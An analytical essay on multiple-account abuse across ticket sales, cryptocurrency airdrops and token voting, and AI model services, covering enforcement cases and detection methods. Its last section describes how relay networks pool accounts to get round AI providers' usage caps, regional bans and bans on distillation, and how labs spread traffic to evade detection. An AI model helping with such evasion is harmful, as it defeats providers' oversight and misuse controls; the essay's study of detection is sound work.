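Ticketmaster handles ticketing for about 80% of major US concert venues. It compares names, billing addresses, card numbers and internet addresses to check whether one person is exceeding a limit, so a broker who wants to buy more than the limit has to vary all of them. According to the FTC, KIG obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts between November 2020 and January 2024, many of them under invented names, gave false or unrelated addresses, and paid with thousands of card numbers. Some were virtual numbers. The card issuer knows these belong to one customer, but a ticket seller sees them as unrelated.

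KIG also bought accounts from strangers. Its flyers in Baltimore offered people $5 to open an account, plus $5 to $20 each time the account received a code for an early sale.

The table compares two of KIG's shows with two from the government's October 2026 lawsuit against REPS & Company, a San Diego broker. Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026) describes the lawsuit. The last two columns give the broker's alleged gain per ticket and per account for each show.

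| Broker and show | Accounts | Tickets | Gain per ticket | Gain per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIG, Taylor Swift, Las Vegas | 49 | 273 | $437 | $2,433 |
| REPS, Beyoncé, Kansas City | 1,300 | 7,624 | $109 | $641 |
| REPS, Pitbull, near Syracuse | 700 | 5,430 | $22 | $171 |
| KIG, Bruce Springsteen, New Jersey | 277 | 1,530 | $14 | $75 |

Even at the Springsteen show, an account earned three times the $25 that KIG would have paid a recruit, at most, for a new account and one code. Under the cost condition, splitting would have been unprofitable at the Swift show only if an account cost more than $2,433. KIG could also reuse the accounts for the next concert.

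The Springsteen accounts bought an average of 5.5 tickets each, so some must have individually exceeded the limit of four. Ticketmaster's order menu stops a customer from choosing too many tickets in one transaction, but that alone does not prevent a second order.

### The BOTS Act

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to circumvent a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits. It also bars anyone who took part in such a purchase, or who knew or should have known about it, from reselling the tickets. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it does not apply to sneaker sales.

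The government brought the first cases in January 2021 against three ticket companies and the people who ran them. The Department of Justice lists penalties of $16 million, $11.2 million and $4.4 million. But the defendants could not afford these sums, so the FTC settled for $3.7 million in total.

The gap was even larger in July 2026, when the FTC settled with Elite Events, a Georgia ticket broker. The penalty was more than $10.7 million, but Elite and its owners have to pay only $300,000 unless they lied about their finances. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the FTC said Elite made over $3.5 million in profit on 86,869 tickets to events where it exceeded the limit. A broker who expects to lose less than a tenth of the profit has little reason to stop, even if the FTC catches every offender.

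The settlement also permanently bars Elite's owners from using multiple accounts to get round limits and from paying with cards in other people's names. Elite's business was built on both practices, so the ban could cost it far more than the fine. However, earlier promises of this kind do not seem to have worked well. A 2021 Department of Justice complaint describes brokers who had already agreed with New York to stop using ticket bots. KIG's chief strategic officer, Taylor Kurth, signed a similar agreement with Washington State in 2018, before most of the purchases in the FTC's case.

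Key Investment Group (KIG) denies breaking the law. In a public reply that Business2Community quotes, it warned that under the FTC's reading anyone who "uses more than one account" could be in violation. KIG's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that Congress meant the Act to stop bots. According to Pollstar, KIG said that people had made its purchases using digital tools, and that Ticketmaster knew about those tools and did not really enforce its limits.

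On 29 April 2026 Judge George Levi Russell III refused to dismiss the case and found that the Act can apply to purchases by people. On this reading, it should not matter whether a person, a script or an AI agent places the order. KIG had also sued to challenge the FTC's case. *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed that suit on 9 June because KIG could raise its constitutional arguments in the FTC's case, which was still open.

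### A ticket seller that also earns from resale

Ticketmaster collects a fee when it first sells a ticket and another if the buyer resells it on Ticketmaster's site, so it has a financial reason to tolerate brokers. In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they deliberately tolerated them. The FTC quotes an internal email in which a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" when brokers exceed limits.

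Ticketmaster could identify some of these brokers long before the government sued them. An internal slide from 2018 listed five who together controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 concert tickets. KIG had 3,188 of the accounts, and REPS had 1,074. Ticketmaster estimated on the slide that filtering out the five brokers' concert tickets could reduce its operating income by $959,000. The FTC sued KIG almost seven years later, and REPS was not sued until 2026.

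Ticketmaster also offered brokers a program called TradeDesk, which displayed tickets from many accounts together so that a broker could manage their resale. The company was thus already grouping accounts by owner, though for a different purpose. According to the FTC, it decided against outside identity verification in 2021 because this would be "too effective". The seller largely controls the probability of detection in the cost condition, and may prefer to keep it low if it earns income from resale. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, puts the resale fees at issue for 2019 to 2024 at $3.7 billion.

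Live Nation replies that the FTC has turned the Act against the companies it was meant to protect. Ticketmaster says it has spent more than $1 billion since 2010 on countering scalpers and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). Blocking bots does not address the main allegation, because people did much of the buying in these cases. REPS allegedly hired buyers in the Philippines, and Elite employed hundreds of agents, many of them abroad.

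Live Nation also argues, more persuasively, that making ticket sellers liable gives them a reason to close their resale sites or drop their purchase limits, since brokers cannot circumvent limits that do not exist. But sellers do not always choose the limits. AXS, a rival of Ticketmaster, tells customers that its clients often set them, and those clients could object if a seller stopped enforcing them, though Ticketmaster's market share makes it harder for a dissatisfied artist to switch to another seller.

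On 28 September 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Ticketmaster responded that the lawsuit is "misguided and will ultimately fail" (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). On 19 November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike ten of Live Nation's twelve defences. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation wants it in October 2028.

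### One account per person

From 2021, Ticketmaster's purchase policy required each account to belong to a different person and prohibited using several accounts to exceed a ticket limit. Its support staff did not always follow this policy. In February 2024, after learning of the FTC's investigation, KIG wrote to Ticketmaster under a false name to report that it had used 19 accounts to buy 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert with a six-ticket limit. KIG asked Ticketmaster to cancel the orders, but a support agent replied that "the ticket limit is applied per account to ensure fair access". The agent added that using different accounts and cards was within the guidelines and that KIG was free to transfer or sell the tickets.

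The written policy set a cap per person, but the support agent described a cap per account, under which KIG had done nothing wrong. One agent's reply does not prove a company policy, and KIG had a motive for creating a record of its honesty. A Ticketmaster policy in force since 12 August 2025 prohibits using multiple accounts, payment methods, email addresses or home addresses to get round a limit. AXS can apply its limits to a whole household, which would also stop family members from each buying the full allowance.

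Such rules require checking that each account belongs to a different person. Verifying every buyer against an identity document or a taxpayer number would seriously hinder KIG, which relied heavily on invented names. It would do less to stop a broker who hires real people. Before a Tate McRae concert in Cleveland, Elite's chief operations officer emailed more than fifty employees and agents, telling them to "buy all we can" and to switch to a new account, card and email address if they had already bought tickets. Elite bought 409 tickets through at least 55 accounts. The limits for McRae's concerts ranged from four to eight tickets. With one verified account each, fifty people could have bought 400 tickets under an eight-ticket limit, almost as many as Elite did, but only 200 under a four-ticket limit. Elite would then have had to recruit about fifty more people to match its total.

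### Sneaker draws

When a sneaker company sells a limited edition to whoever orders first, bots have an advantage because they can fill in the order form almost instantly and through many accounts. The company can remove the advantage of speed by accepting entries for a set period and drawing the winners at random, but extra entries still improve the chance of winning.

If each entry has a 2% chance of winning, the chance that n entries all lose is 0.98 to the power n. For 100 entries that is about 13%, so someone who enters 100 times has about an 87% chance of winning at least one pair, and wins two pairs on average.

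Entering a draw many times lowers other people's chances of winning. Suppose 50,000 people enter a draw for 1,000 pairs of sneakers, and 500 of them enter 100 times each. The total rises from 50,000 entries to 99,500. The 500 repeat entrants, 1% of the people in the draw, can expect to win about half the sneakers, while everyone else's chance falls from 2% to about 1%.

Filtering has to be very thorough to restore equal odds. If the company removes 90 of someone's 100 entries, the remaining ten still give that person an 18% chance of winning at the original odds, nine times an honest entrant's chance.

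As in the toy shop's lottery, a draw makes each extra account less valuable, but cheap accounts can still be profitable. If a pair of sneakers resells for $150 more than its shop price, a 2% chance to buy it is worth $3, more than ten times the average price of an American phone verification.

KIG's flyers show how a reseller can also avoid paying much for losing entries. The codes came from Ticketmaster's Verified Fan program, in which people register before a sale and only some receive access. KIG offered a one-time $5 for an account and further payment only if the account received a code. If KIG paid $20 per code and an account had a 2% chance of receiving one, the expected payment for each registration after the first would be 40 cents.

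### Reducing the gain from resale

Instead of limiting purchases, sellers could charge more. Across 3,261 concerts and other live performances, KIG resold its tickets for 12% more than it had paid, or about $18 a ticket. Alston (2026) reports in *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* that REPS made nearly $121 million on tickets that cost it more than $1.3 billion, a gain of about 9%. If sellers had charged 12% more for every ticket and resale prices had stayed the same, both brokers' average gains would have disappeared.

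A few tours were much more profitable than the average, though. Swift's concerts accounted for less than 1% of the tickets in KIG's total but about a fifth of the gain. Removing that gain would have meant raising the average price from $327 to $861, which would have excluded many of the fans the low price was meant to help. A smaller increase might have been enough if brokers' own purchases had pushed up the resale price, as the FTC alleges they did for McRae's tour.

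A cap on resale prices keeps the original price low. It also works no matter how many accounts a broker has, because it applies when the ticket is resold. But a generous cap still allows a large profit on the most popular shows. If the law let people resell tickets for 10% more than they paid, a broker who bought a six-ticket allowance at KIG's average Swift price could still make $196, nearly eight times the $25 cost of a recruited account with one code. A cap at the original price would eliminate that gain, and the broker would lose money after fees.

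A strict cap on resale prices would be difficult to enforce. Live Nation warns that closing official resale sites would push fans towards unregulated sellers, and a cap could have the same effect. Live Nation earns fees from resale, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the risk is real because a buyer willing to pay $861 and a broker holding a $327 ticket both gain from a private sale. However, brokers as large as Elite need to reach many buyers. Elite sold through StubHub, SeatGeek and a few other large marketplaces, so enforcing a cap on those sites would at least disrupt its business.

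Non-transferable tickets are a stronger measure if the venue checks names at the door. A broker with tickets in 49 invented names would then be unable to resell them. The rule also leaves honest buyers who fall ill with tickets they cannot use, unless the seller gives refunds or lets them return tickets for sale at the original price. In the Bad Bunny case, the organizer was not authorizing refunds, and Ticketmaster offered only resale or transfer.

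## Cryptocurrency airdrops and token voting

Ticketmaster can compare its buyers' names and card numbers, but a cryptocurrency project usually has neither because its users appear only as wallets. A wallet is an address on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, and whoever holds the matching cryptographic key controls it. Anyone can create a wallet instantly, without registering or paying. But the ledger shows every payment a wallet makes, so anyone can look for signs that several wallets belong to the same person.

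An airdrop is a free distribution of tokens, usually to people who have already used a service. Projects hope airdrops will attract users and spread control, since the tokens often carry votes on how the service should work. Projects gave away tokens worth $4.56 billion in 2023, according to *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023).

### Why payment per wallet invites farming

In industry slang, farmers are people who use a service mainly to qualify for its airdrop, often with many wallets. Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply, gave its users 1.162 billion tokens in March 2023. Under the Arbitrum Foundation's *$ARB airdrop eligibility and distribution specifications*, wallets earned points for activity. A wallet with three points, the minimum, received 1,250 tokens if it earned them before a software upgrade in August 2022, and half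 as many if it earned them later. A wallet with twelve or more points received 10,250.

A wallet could earn three points, the minimum score, by moving funds to Arbitrum and making five transactions spread over two months. Earning twelve points required, among other things, more than $50,000 in transactions or deposits. Nine wallets with the minimum score received 11,250 tokens in total, more than the largest user could get with one wallet.

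Farming still has costs. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied 150 groups of wallets that Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, disqualified from its 2022 airdrop. A wallet that moved at least $1,000 in two or more transfers earned about $44 in tokens at their launch price. Moving $2,000 doubled that and moving $3,000 tripled it, but moving more earned nothing extra. Early users also received a bonus. Without the bonus, moving $30,000 through one wallet would have earned $131, while splitting it evenly across ten would have earned $1,310.

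The farmer needed less than $30,000, because the same money could pass through one wallet after another. Douceur's resource tests have the same weakness when the tester checks newcomers one at a time.

Luo and colleagues calculated that 104 of the 150 groups would have profited if Hop had not caught them, most by less than $10,000. The other 46 would have paid more in fees than they received. Fees can therefore deter some farming even when wallets are free, though farmers had to guess the tokens' value in advance. The farmers Hop missed may also have been more skilled and more profitable than those it caught.

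### Finding linked wallets

Investigators usually start by tracing payments. A new wallet needs some cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to fund it, and a farmer with many wallets will probably want to gather the proceeds in one place. Arbitrum's investigators drew a graph with a point for each wallet and a line for each payment. Their published notes, *sybil detection*, describe a second graph that used only the first payment into each wallet and the last payment out.

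In 83 of the 150 Hop groups, one address had funded more than 80% of the other wallets. In 46, one address had collected money from more than 80% of the other wallets. These figures probably overstate how common the patterns are among farmers, because organizers look for such links when deciding whether to accept a report.

Funding links are least useful when the money comes from an exchange, a company where customers buy and sell cryptocurrency. An exchange pays out withdrawals from shared wallets, so its customers all appear to have the same funder. Arbitrum's investigators removed exchanges from the graph, which also removed the links between farmers' wallets funded that way. An outside audit, X-explore and WuBlockchain's *Advanced Analysis For Arbitrum Airdrop* (2023), found 1,001 wallets that had each withdrawn about $4 from the exchange FTX over the same two days and together received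 1.04 million tokens. Another farmer gathered the funds from 198 wallets only after Arbitrum stopped collecting data. Funding links can also make different people look like one farmer, since people send money to friends and relatives.

The FTX withdrawals stand out because they were nearly identical, and investigators also look for wallets with similar activity. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) grouped such wallets in data from Hop, then looked for regular transfers among them. Luo and colleagues searched for chains of transfers in which each came within 30 minutes of the last and differed from it in value by no more than 1%. In 74 of the 150 Hop groups, more than half of the wallets took part in such chains. The same was true of 161 of the 198 groups that users had reported to LayerZero, a service that passes messages between blockchains, although the LayerZero data did not directly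 identify the recipients.

A farmer can make wallets look less alike by varying the times and amounts of their transactions. X-explore and WuBlockchain found 202 wallets with slightly different records on Arbitrum but identical records on Optimism, a network Arbitrum had not checked. Honest users who follow the same online guide may also behave almost identically. Nansen, the analytics firm that helped design the airdrop, acknowledged in *An On-Chain Distribution Model for the Arbitrum Community* that farmers and genuine users can leave exactly the same patterns.

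Arbitrum's investigators turned these links into clusters by separating the graph into groups of connected wallets. A few chance payments can join unrelated people, so the investigators split the largest groups with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of wallets with many links to each other and few to the rest. Splitting can also break a real farm into pieces small enough to escape attention.

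The investigators then have to decide how large a cluster must be before they act. Many honest people keep several wallets, and Arbitrum mainly looked for clusters of more than 20. Nansen made a similar choice when it screened wallets for the 2025 airdrop of Linea, another Ethereum network. Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* reports that Nansen first flagged 654,443 of 1,297,203 wallets, then raised its thresholds to target operations with typically around 20 wallets or more. This spared 137,483 wallets and left 516,960 flagged. A careful person with 15 wallets could therefore probably collect 15 rewards.

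X-explore and WuBlockchain found that 279,328 of the wallets that received Arbitrum's tokens belonged to more than 60,000 groups. These groups averaged fewer than five wallets each and together received 48% of the tokens. Some of them must be friends who pay one another, but people with a few wallets each may together have taken more than the large farms did.

The last step is to hear appeals. Linea opened a portal where people could dispute a flag, but it is difficult to prove that you don't control somebody else's wallet, especially as Nansen kept the details of its method secret. On Linea's forum, *Design After Nansen's Sybil Filtering Report* complained instead that Nansen had been too lenient, and proposed requiring a payment card that comes with an identity check. Other users replied that the card was unavailable in their countries, that they wanted to stay anonymous, or that farmers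 could buy verified identities.

### Arbitrum, LayerZero and Linea compared

The table adds LayerZero's 2024 airdrop to the other two. The LayerZero figures come from *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), an announcement on the project's site, and from crypto.news and The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024). Linea's final count comes from its *FAQs*.

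| | Arbitrum (2023) | LayerZero (2024) | Linea (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets considered | about 2.3 million | almost 6 million | 1,297,203 |
| Flagged as Sybils | about 135,000 | 803,093 (preliminary) | 516,960 |
| Eligible for tokens | 625,143 | 1.28 million | 749,662 |

The flagged shares are not directly comparable because the projects started with different pools of wallets. Arbitrum and LayerZero started with every wallet that had used the network, including many that would not have qualified anyway. Linea started with wallets that had earned points and passed a "proof of humanity" check, which was supposed to show that each belonged to a different person. Nansen still flagged 40% of them. Linea already knew that the check could be evaded, and Unchained reported that Linea had paused its points program in May 2024 because Sybils were getting through.

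Arbitrum may have caught slightly less than half of the Sybil wallets in its airdrop. It flagged 135,000 wallets, and X-explore and WuBlockchain estimated that another 148,595 Sybil wallets received 21.8% of the tokens given to users. This comparison assumes that every wallet Arbitrum flagged was a Sybil. The estimate is also uncertain, because X-explore did not publish an error rate and was advertising its own detection at the time.

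Sources also disagree about what happened to the wallets Arbitrum caught. Nansen wrote that the project excluded them, but the Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts* describes merging each cluster into a single recipient. Merging would leave a farmer with one reward, like everyone else, and would do less harm to an honest person flagged by mistake.

Some of the disputes were about who deserved a reward. LayerZero's examples of Sybil activity included sending one cent back and forth between blockchains and using certain apps popular with farmers, but someone with a single wallet could do either. Linea required at least 2,000 points, which excluded a range of scores in which, according to the forum post, up to half the wallets were Sybils. The cutoff would also have excluded a forum member who had used Linea for more than a year but had earned fewer than 1,000 points.

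There is little independent evidence of how often these methods flag honest users. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that found 92% of the known Sybil wallets in its test and scored above 90% on every other measure. But such a test counts only Sybils that somebody has already labeled, and even a precise method can flag many honest wallets. If 90% of the wallets that Nansen flagged for Linea were Sybils, almost 52,000 would still be honest.

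Projects also have a reason not to search thoroughly for Sybils before an airdrop, because farmers make a service seem popular. LayerZero carried 348,000 messages on the day before it stopped counting activity toward its airdrop. By 17 June 2024 the daily count had dropped to 31,000, which The Block attributed to Sybils leaving. The count recovered to 300,000, however, around the time the token launched.

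### Paying farmers to confess

In May 2024, LayerZero gave farmers two weeks to report their own wallets. Those who did would keep 15% of their tokens, "no questions asked", while those it caught later would get nothing. It then offered informants 10% of the tokens due to any wallets they exposed. Under the rules in LayerZero's *sybil report*, each report had to cover at least 20 wallets and explain the evidence, and only the first valid report of a wallet earned a bounty.

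Luo and colleagues show when a farmer should accept such an offer. Let R be the value of the farmer's tokens and p the chance of getting caught. A farmer gets 0.15R by confessing and an average of (1 − p)R by staying silent. Confessing is therefore better on average only if p is greater than 85%, although a farmer who dislikes risk might confess at a lower probability.

Owners had reported about 100,000 of their own wallets as Sybils by 13 May, four days before the deadline, according to ForkLog (2024). These made up about one-eighth of the 803,093 wallets on LayerZero's preliminary list. LayerZero had first flagged more than 2 million, then tightened its criteria to avoid accusing real users. Some of the reported wallets might have escaped detection otherwise, but owners also collected 15% for wallets that LayerZero would have found anyway.

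The confessions can also help catch other farmers. LayerZero's head, Bryan Pellegrino, expected them to reveal people who used the same software. In Luo and colleagues' model, each confession raises the risk for those who stay silent, so a few early confessions could lead to many more.

However, a repeated amnesty would make farming safer. Suppose a wallet costs $20 in fees and would earn $200 in tokens. If farmers can count on keeping 15%, they make a profit of at least $10 per wallet, even if the project would have caught every one. The bounty has a similar weakness, since a farmer could try to collect it by reporting their own wallets under another name.

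LayerZero also asked recipients to donate 10 cents for each token they claimed, when the tokens were worth about $3. This did not discourage splitting tokens across wallets, because the total donation was the same for one wallet or a hundred.

### Making the reward harder to farm

Monad, a newer blockchain, tried to avoid rewarding cheap activity. The Monad Foundation's *The MON Airdrop* (2025) explains that rewarding repeated small transactions would have left real users with a share "dwarfed by a much larger portion given to bots". The foundation instead looked for people who had kept substantial sums in well-known financial services, traded heavily or owned certain digital collectibles. It also chose contributors by hand and hired a firm to remove Sybils. The airdrop went to 5,500 members of Monad's community and nearly 225,000 other people.

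Money that has to stay in one wallet for months can't qualify another wallet at the same time, so these criteria avoid the problem with Hop's rule. They also favor people who are already wealthy or well known, and Monad admitted that it had probably missed many deserving people.

### Votes that splitting multiplies

Airdropped tokens often give their holders votes, usually one per token. A person with 100 tokens has 100 votes whether they keep the tokens in one wallet or fifty, so splitting them gains nothing. However, someone with a million tokens can outvote thousands of small holders. Farmers who obtained more than their share of an airdrop can also gain influence if they keep the tokens, but many recipients don't keep theirs. Messias and colleagues found that 59% of the tokens airdropped by the exchange 1inch, and 48% of those from Optimism's first airdrop, went to an exchange the first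 time the recipient moved them. They mainly blame farmers, but ordinary users also sell free tokens, and in either case the buyers get the votes.

Quadratic voting is meant to reduce the advantage of wealth. Casting v votes costs v² credits, so B credits buy √B votes. If a voter divides the credits evenly among n wallets, each wallet has B/n credits and can cast √(B/n) votes. The total is

n × √(B/n) = √(n × B)

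Under quadratic voting, a voter with 100 credits can cast 10 votes from one wallet, 20 by splitting the credits evenly across 4 wallets, or 100 by splitting them across 100 wallets. An even split works best because each additional vote from the same wallet takes more credits than the last. With 100 wallets, every vote takes one credit, so the voter avoids this increase entirely. If the system gives each wallet its own 100 credits, a voter with 100 wallets can cast 1,000 votes.

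A moderate price for extra wallets would not prevent this. If a second wallet costs our voter 40 credits, the remaining 60, split evenly between the two wallets, buy almost 11 votes, still more than the original 10. The second wallet is worth buying at any price below half the voter's budget.

### Gitcoin's funding rounds

Gitcoin uses a related formula, quadratic funding, to distribute money to open-source software and other public goods. Donors give to projects, and a matching fund adds more to those with many supporters. The formula takes the square root of each donation, adds the roots and squares the sum to get the project's total. If one person gives $100, the total is $100 and there is no match. If 100 people give $1 each, the total is $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching fund. The fund is limited, so Gitcoin scales the matches down.

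One person with 100 wallets can imitate those 100 donors. Dividing B dollars among n wallets raises the project's total from B to n × B, a bigger gain than in quadratic voting. A donor who secretly runs the project also gets the original donation back.

Gitcoin first relied heavily on detection. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that 6.4% of users in the eleventh round, held in 2021, were Sybils, and that software and human reviewers together caught about 83% of them (95% confidence interval 57% to 100%). The most useful clues were shared internet addresses and the creation dates of users' accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Human judgments were the standard for comparison, so the estimate could not include Sybils that fooled the reviewers. Bernardineli estimated that fraud took only 0.61% of the funding.

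Gitcoin also gave more weight to donors who verified accounts elsewhere. Its *GR14 Governance Brief* describes a "Trust Bonus" that raised the weight of a donation in the matching formula from 50% to as much as 150%. Both newcomers and fake donors could still take part without verification, and three unverified wallets had the same nominal weight as one fully verified person. *Closing the gap* explains that Gitcoin ran this system alongside one that removed suspected Sybils.

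For its twentieth round, Gitcoin changed the formula. Under connection-oriented cluster matching, a project receives less matching money if many of its donors give to the same set of projects. If the formula recognized 100 wallets as one cluster and pooled their money before taking the square root, their $100 would earn no more than one person's $100. Gitcoin would not have to prove who owned the wallets or ban anyone. A farmer could disguise the cluster by having the wallets support different projects, but would then be giving money to projects the farmer doesn't care about.

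Honest donors with similar tastes also lose some of their match, which is a particular problem for projects with a small, close-knit community. Gitcoin's *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* described the reduction in Sybil influence as large but incomplete. Gitcoin therefore combined the formula with software that scores each wallet's past transactions, and estimated in *Passport's Model Based Detection* that the two together would distribute matching funds 20% more effectively. The scoring favors people with a long history on Ethereum over newcomers.

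None of this stops a farmer from paying real people for their votes. Gitcoin used a secret ballot in one part of its 24th round, where participants cast 7,427 votes and could not later prove to anyone how they had voted. A buyer therefore could not check that sellers had voted as agreed. Secrecy makes no difference to someone who controls all the wallets, because that person casts the votes and has no need to check them.

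## Multiple accounts on AI model services

Airdrop farmers open extra wallets to collect tokens. Extra accounts on an AI model service give their owner more access to the model, which the owner can resell or use to build a competing model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google limit accounts for several reasons, and pooled accounts get around each kind of limit in a different way.

A free allowance lets newcomers try a model at the company's expense, and someone with 1,000 accounts receives it 1,000 times. According to Cyber Security News, the login-software company Okta tracked more than 105,000 fraudulent attempts to sign up for one AI video service's free trial. The attempts came from only 251 IP addresses.

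Limits on paid accounts ration computing capacity and protect flat-price subscriptions, which lose money on customers who use them fully. A reseller can divide one subscription among several people, who together use up an allowance that one person might not. Many people then pose as one, which is the reverse of a Sybil attack, and resellers often combine the two methods.

Some limits depend on where the customer is. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude, its family of models, in China. Since September 2025 it has also refused any company majority-owned by firms based in regions it does not serve. A reseller with accounts that appear to be in Singapore or Japan can still serve customers in China.

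Companies also watch accounts for misuse, which works best if each account belongs to one customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that looked like one user but was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Banning such an account cuts off all its customers, but they can buy access elsewhere. Someone can also spread a prohibited task over several accounts so that each shows only part of it.

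Finally, limits make it harder to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation can take very many outputs.

### The relay market

Much of the pooled access to Claude passes through relays, which Chinese developers call transfer stations. A customer pays a relay in yuan and sends requests to its server. The relay forwards each request through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes merchants who sell accounts and payment cards, and pools that combine hundreds of accounts into one connection for the relays. When a company bans an account, the pool switches to another.

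Relays are much cheaper than the official service. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* puts the usual discount at 70–90%. Lenhard tracked 49 relays and found median discounts of at least 94% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude use for 425 yuan, about $60. In *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (2026), Dekker found sellers charging 6% of the official price for access through free accounts on Kiro, an Amazon programming tool that runs on Claude. Mentions of these accounts in the Chinese-language channels he followed rose from a few hundred a month in spring 2026 to tens of thousands by midsummer.

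Free credit is one source of the discount. Qian reports that account farmers collect the $5 Anthropic gives to new accounts. Resold at 10% of the official price, the credit brings in 50 cents. An American phone verification costs 26 cents on average, so a farmer with no other costs makes 24 cents per account. At 6% of the official price, the profit falls to 4 cents. Even a cheap additional check could make the farming unprofitable. Larger credits could cover the cost of more checks. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a reseller that hoarded $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud service, each worth $10 at the same 10% price. A developer who uses the credit instead of reselling it gets its full value.

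Relays also resell unused quotas and student discounts, and some of their accounts are paid for with stolen cards. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, who found that many secretly substituted other models for the ones customers had paid for. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for Google's official service.

The relay can also save every request and answer and sell the records as training data. When Qian wrote, no one had verified whether relays did this systematically. Anthropic has since reported that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, and that another, MiniMax, set up its own relay through a shell company, probably to collect them. A lab that buys transcripts needs no accounts of its own, and the requests may all come from ordinary programmers who are each well within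 any reasonable cap.

Regional bans lead some of these programmers to use relays. One commenter on *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* was frustrated at being unable to use Anthropic's services legitimately. The commenter called relays a "lifeline" and accepted that the operators might use the data for distillation. Another doubted that people would pay full price for something they could get for a tenth of it.

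### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all, and one relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

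Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over 30 days this would be 22 exchanges per account per day. A programmer's agent can easily make that many requests in an hour. But Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, which must have averaged several thousand exchanges each. Accounts may also have been busier than these averages, because the large relay network mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

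Suppose a lab wants 16 million exchanges in 30 days from a service that allows each account 100 per day. The lab needs 5,334 accounts. If the provider lowers the cap to 20, the lab needs 26,667 accounts, and every honest customer loses four-fifths of their allowance. At 26 cents per phone verification, the additional accounts cost about $5,500, which is little for a lab training a large model.

Anthropic reported a larger campaign in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. In its September report, Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges from the campaign for May through July. The two periods overlap, but at least 122 million of those exchanges were not in the letter's count, because they came later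 or Anthropic had not yet traced them.

The table compares this campaign with others in the September report. The Zhipu row assumes that all the exchanges passed through the 273 accounts Anthropic identified.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
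| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |

Moonshot's accounts ran at six exchanges a day, so a cap low enough to constrain them would have made Claude useless to most customers. On Alibaba's busiest day, its accounts averaged one exchange every 100 seconds around the clock, so a cap might have slowed them. But in the spring Alibaba had used many more accounts at a far lower rate, and it could presumably have spread the work out again.

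Moonshot's requests were also hard to recognize by their content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from people who thought they were using its own model, Kimi, then showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same. Because real customers wrote these requests, they would look much more like ordinary use than the repetitive prompts Anthropic had described in February.

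### Finding the pools

Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. One prompt of the kind it saw in February asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. That request is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much more suspicious. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized bursts.

Anthropic tries to attribute accounts to an organization and act against all of them together, rather than banning them one at a time. The organization can still find more accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account that carries one lab's traffic may not belong to that lab alone.

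A single company sees only part of a campaign if the lab behind it uses several companies' models. Anthropic says Zhipu collected answers to cybersecurity problems from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that in April 2026 the White House also promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate.

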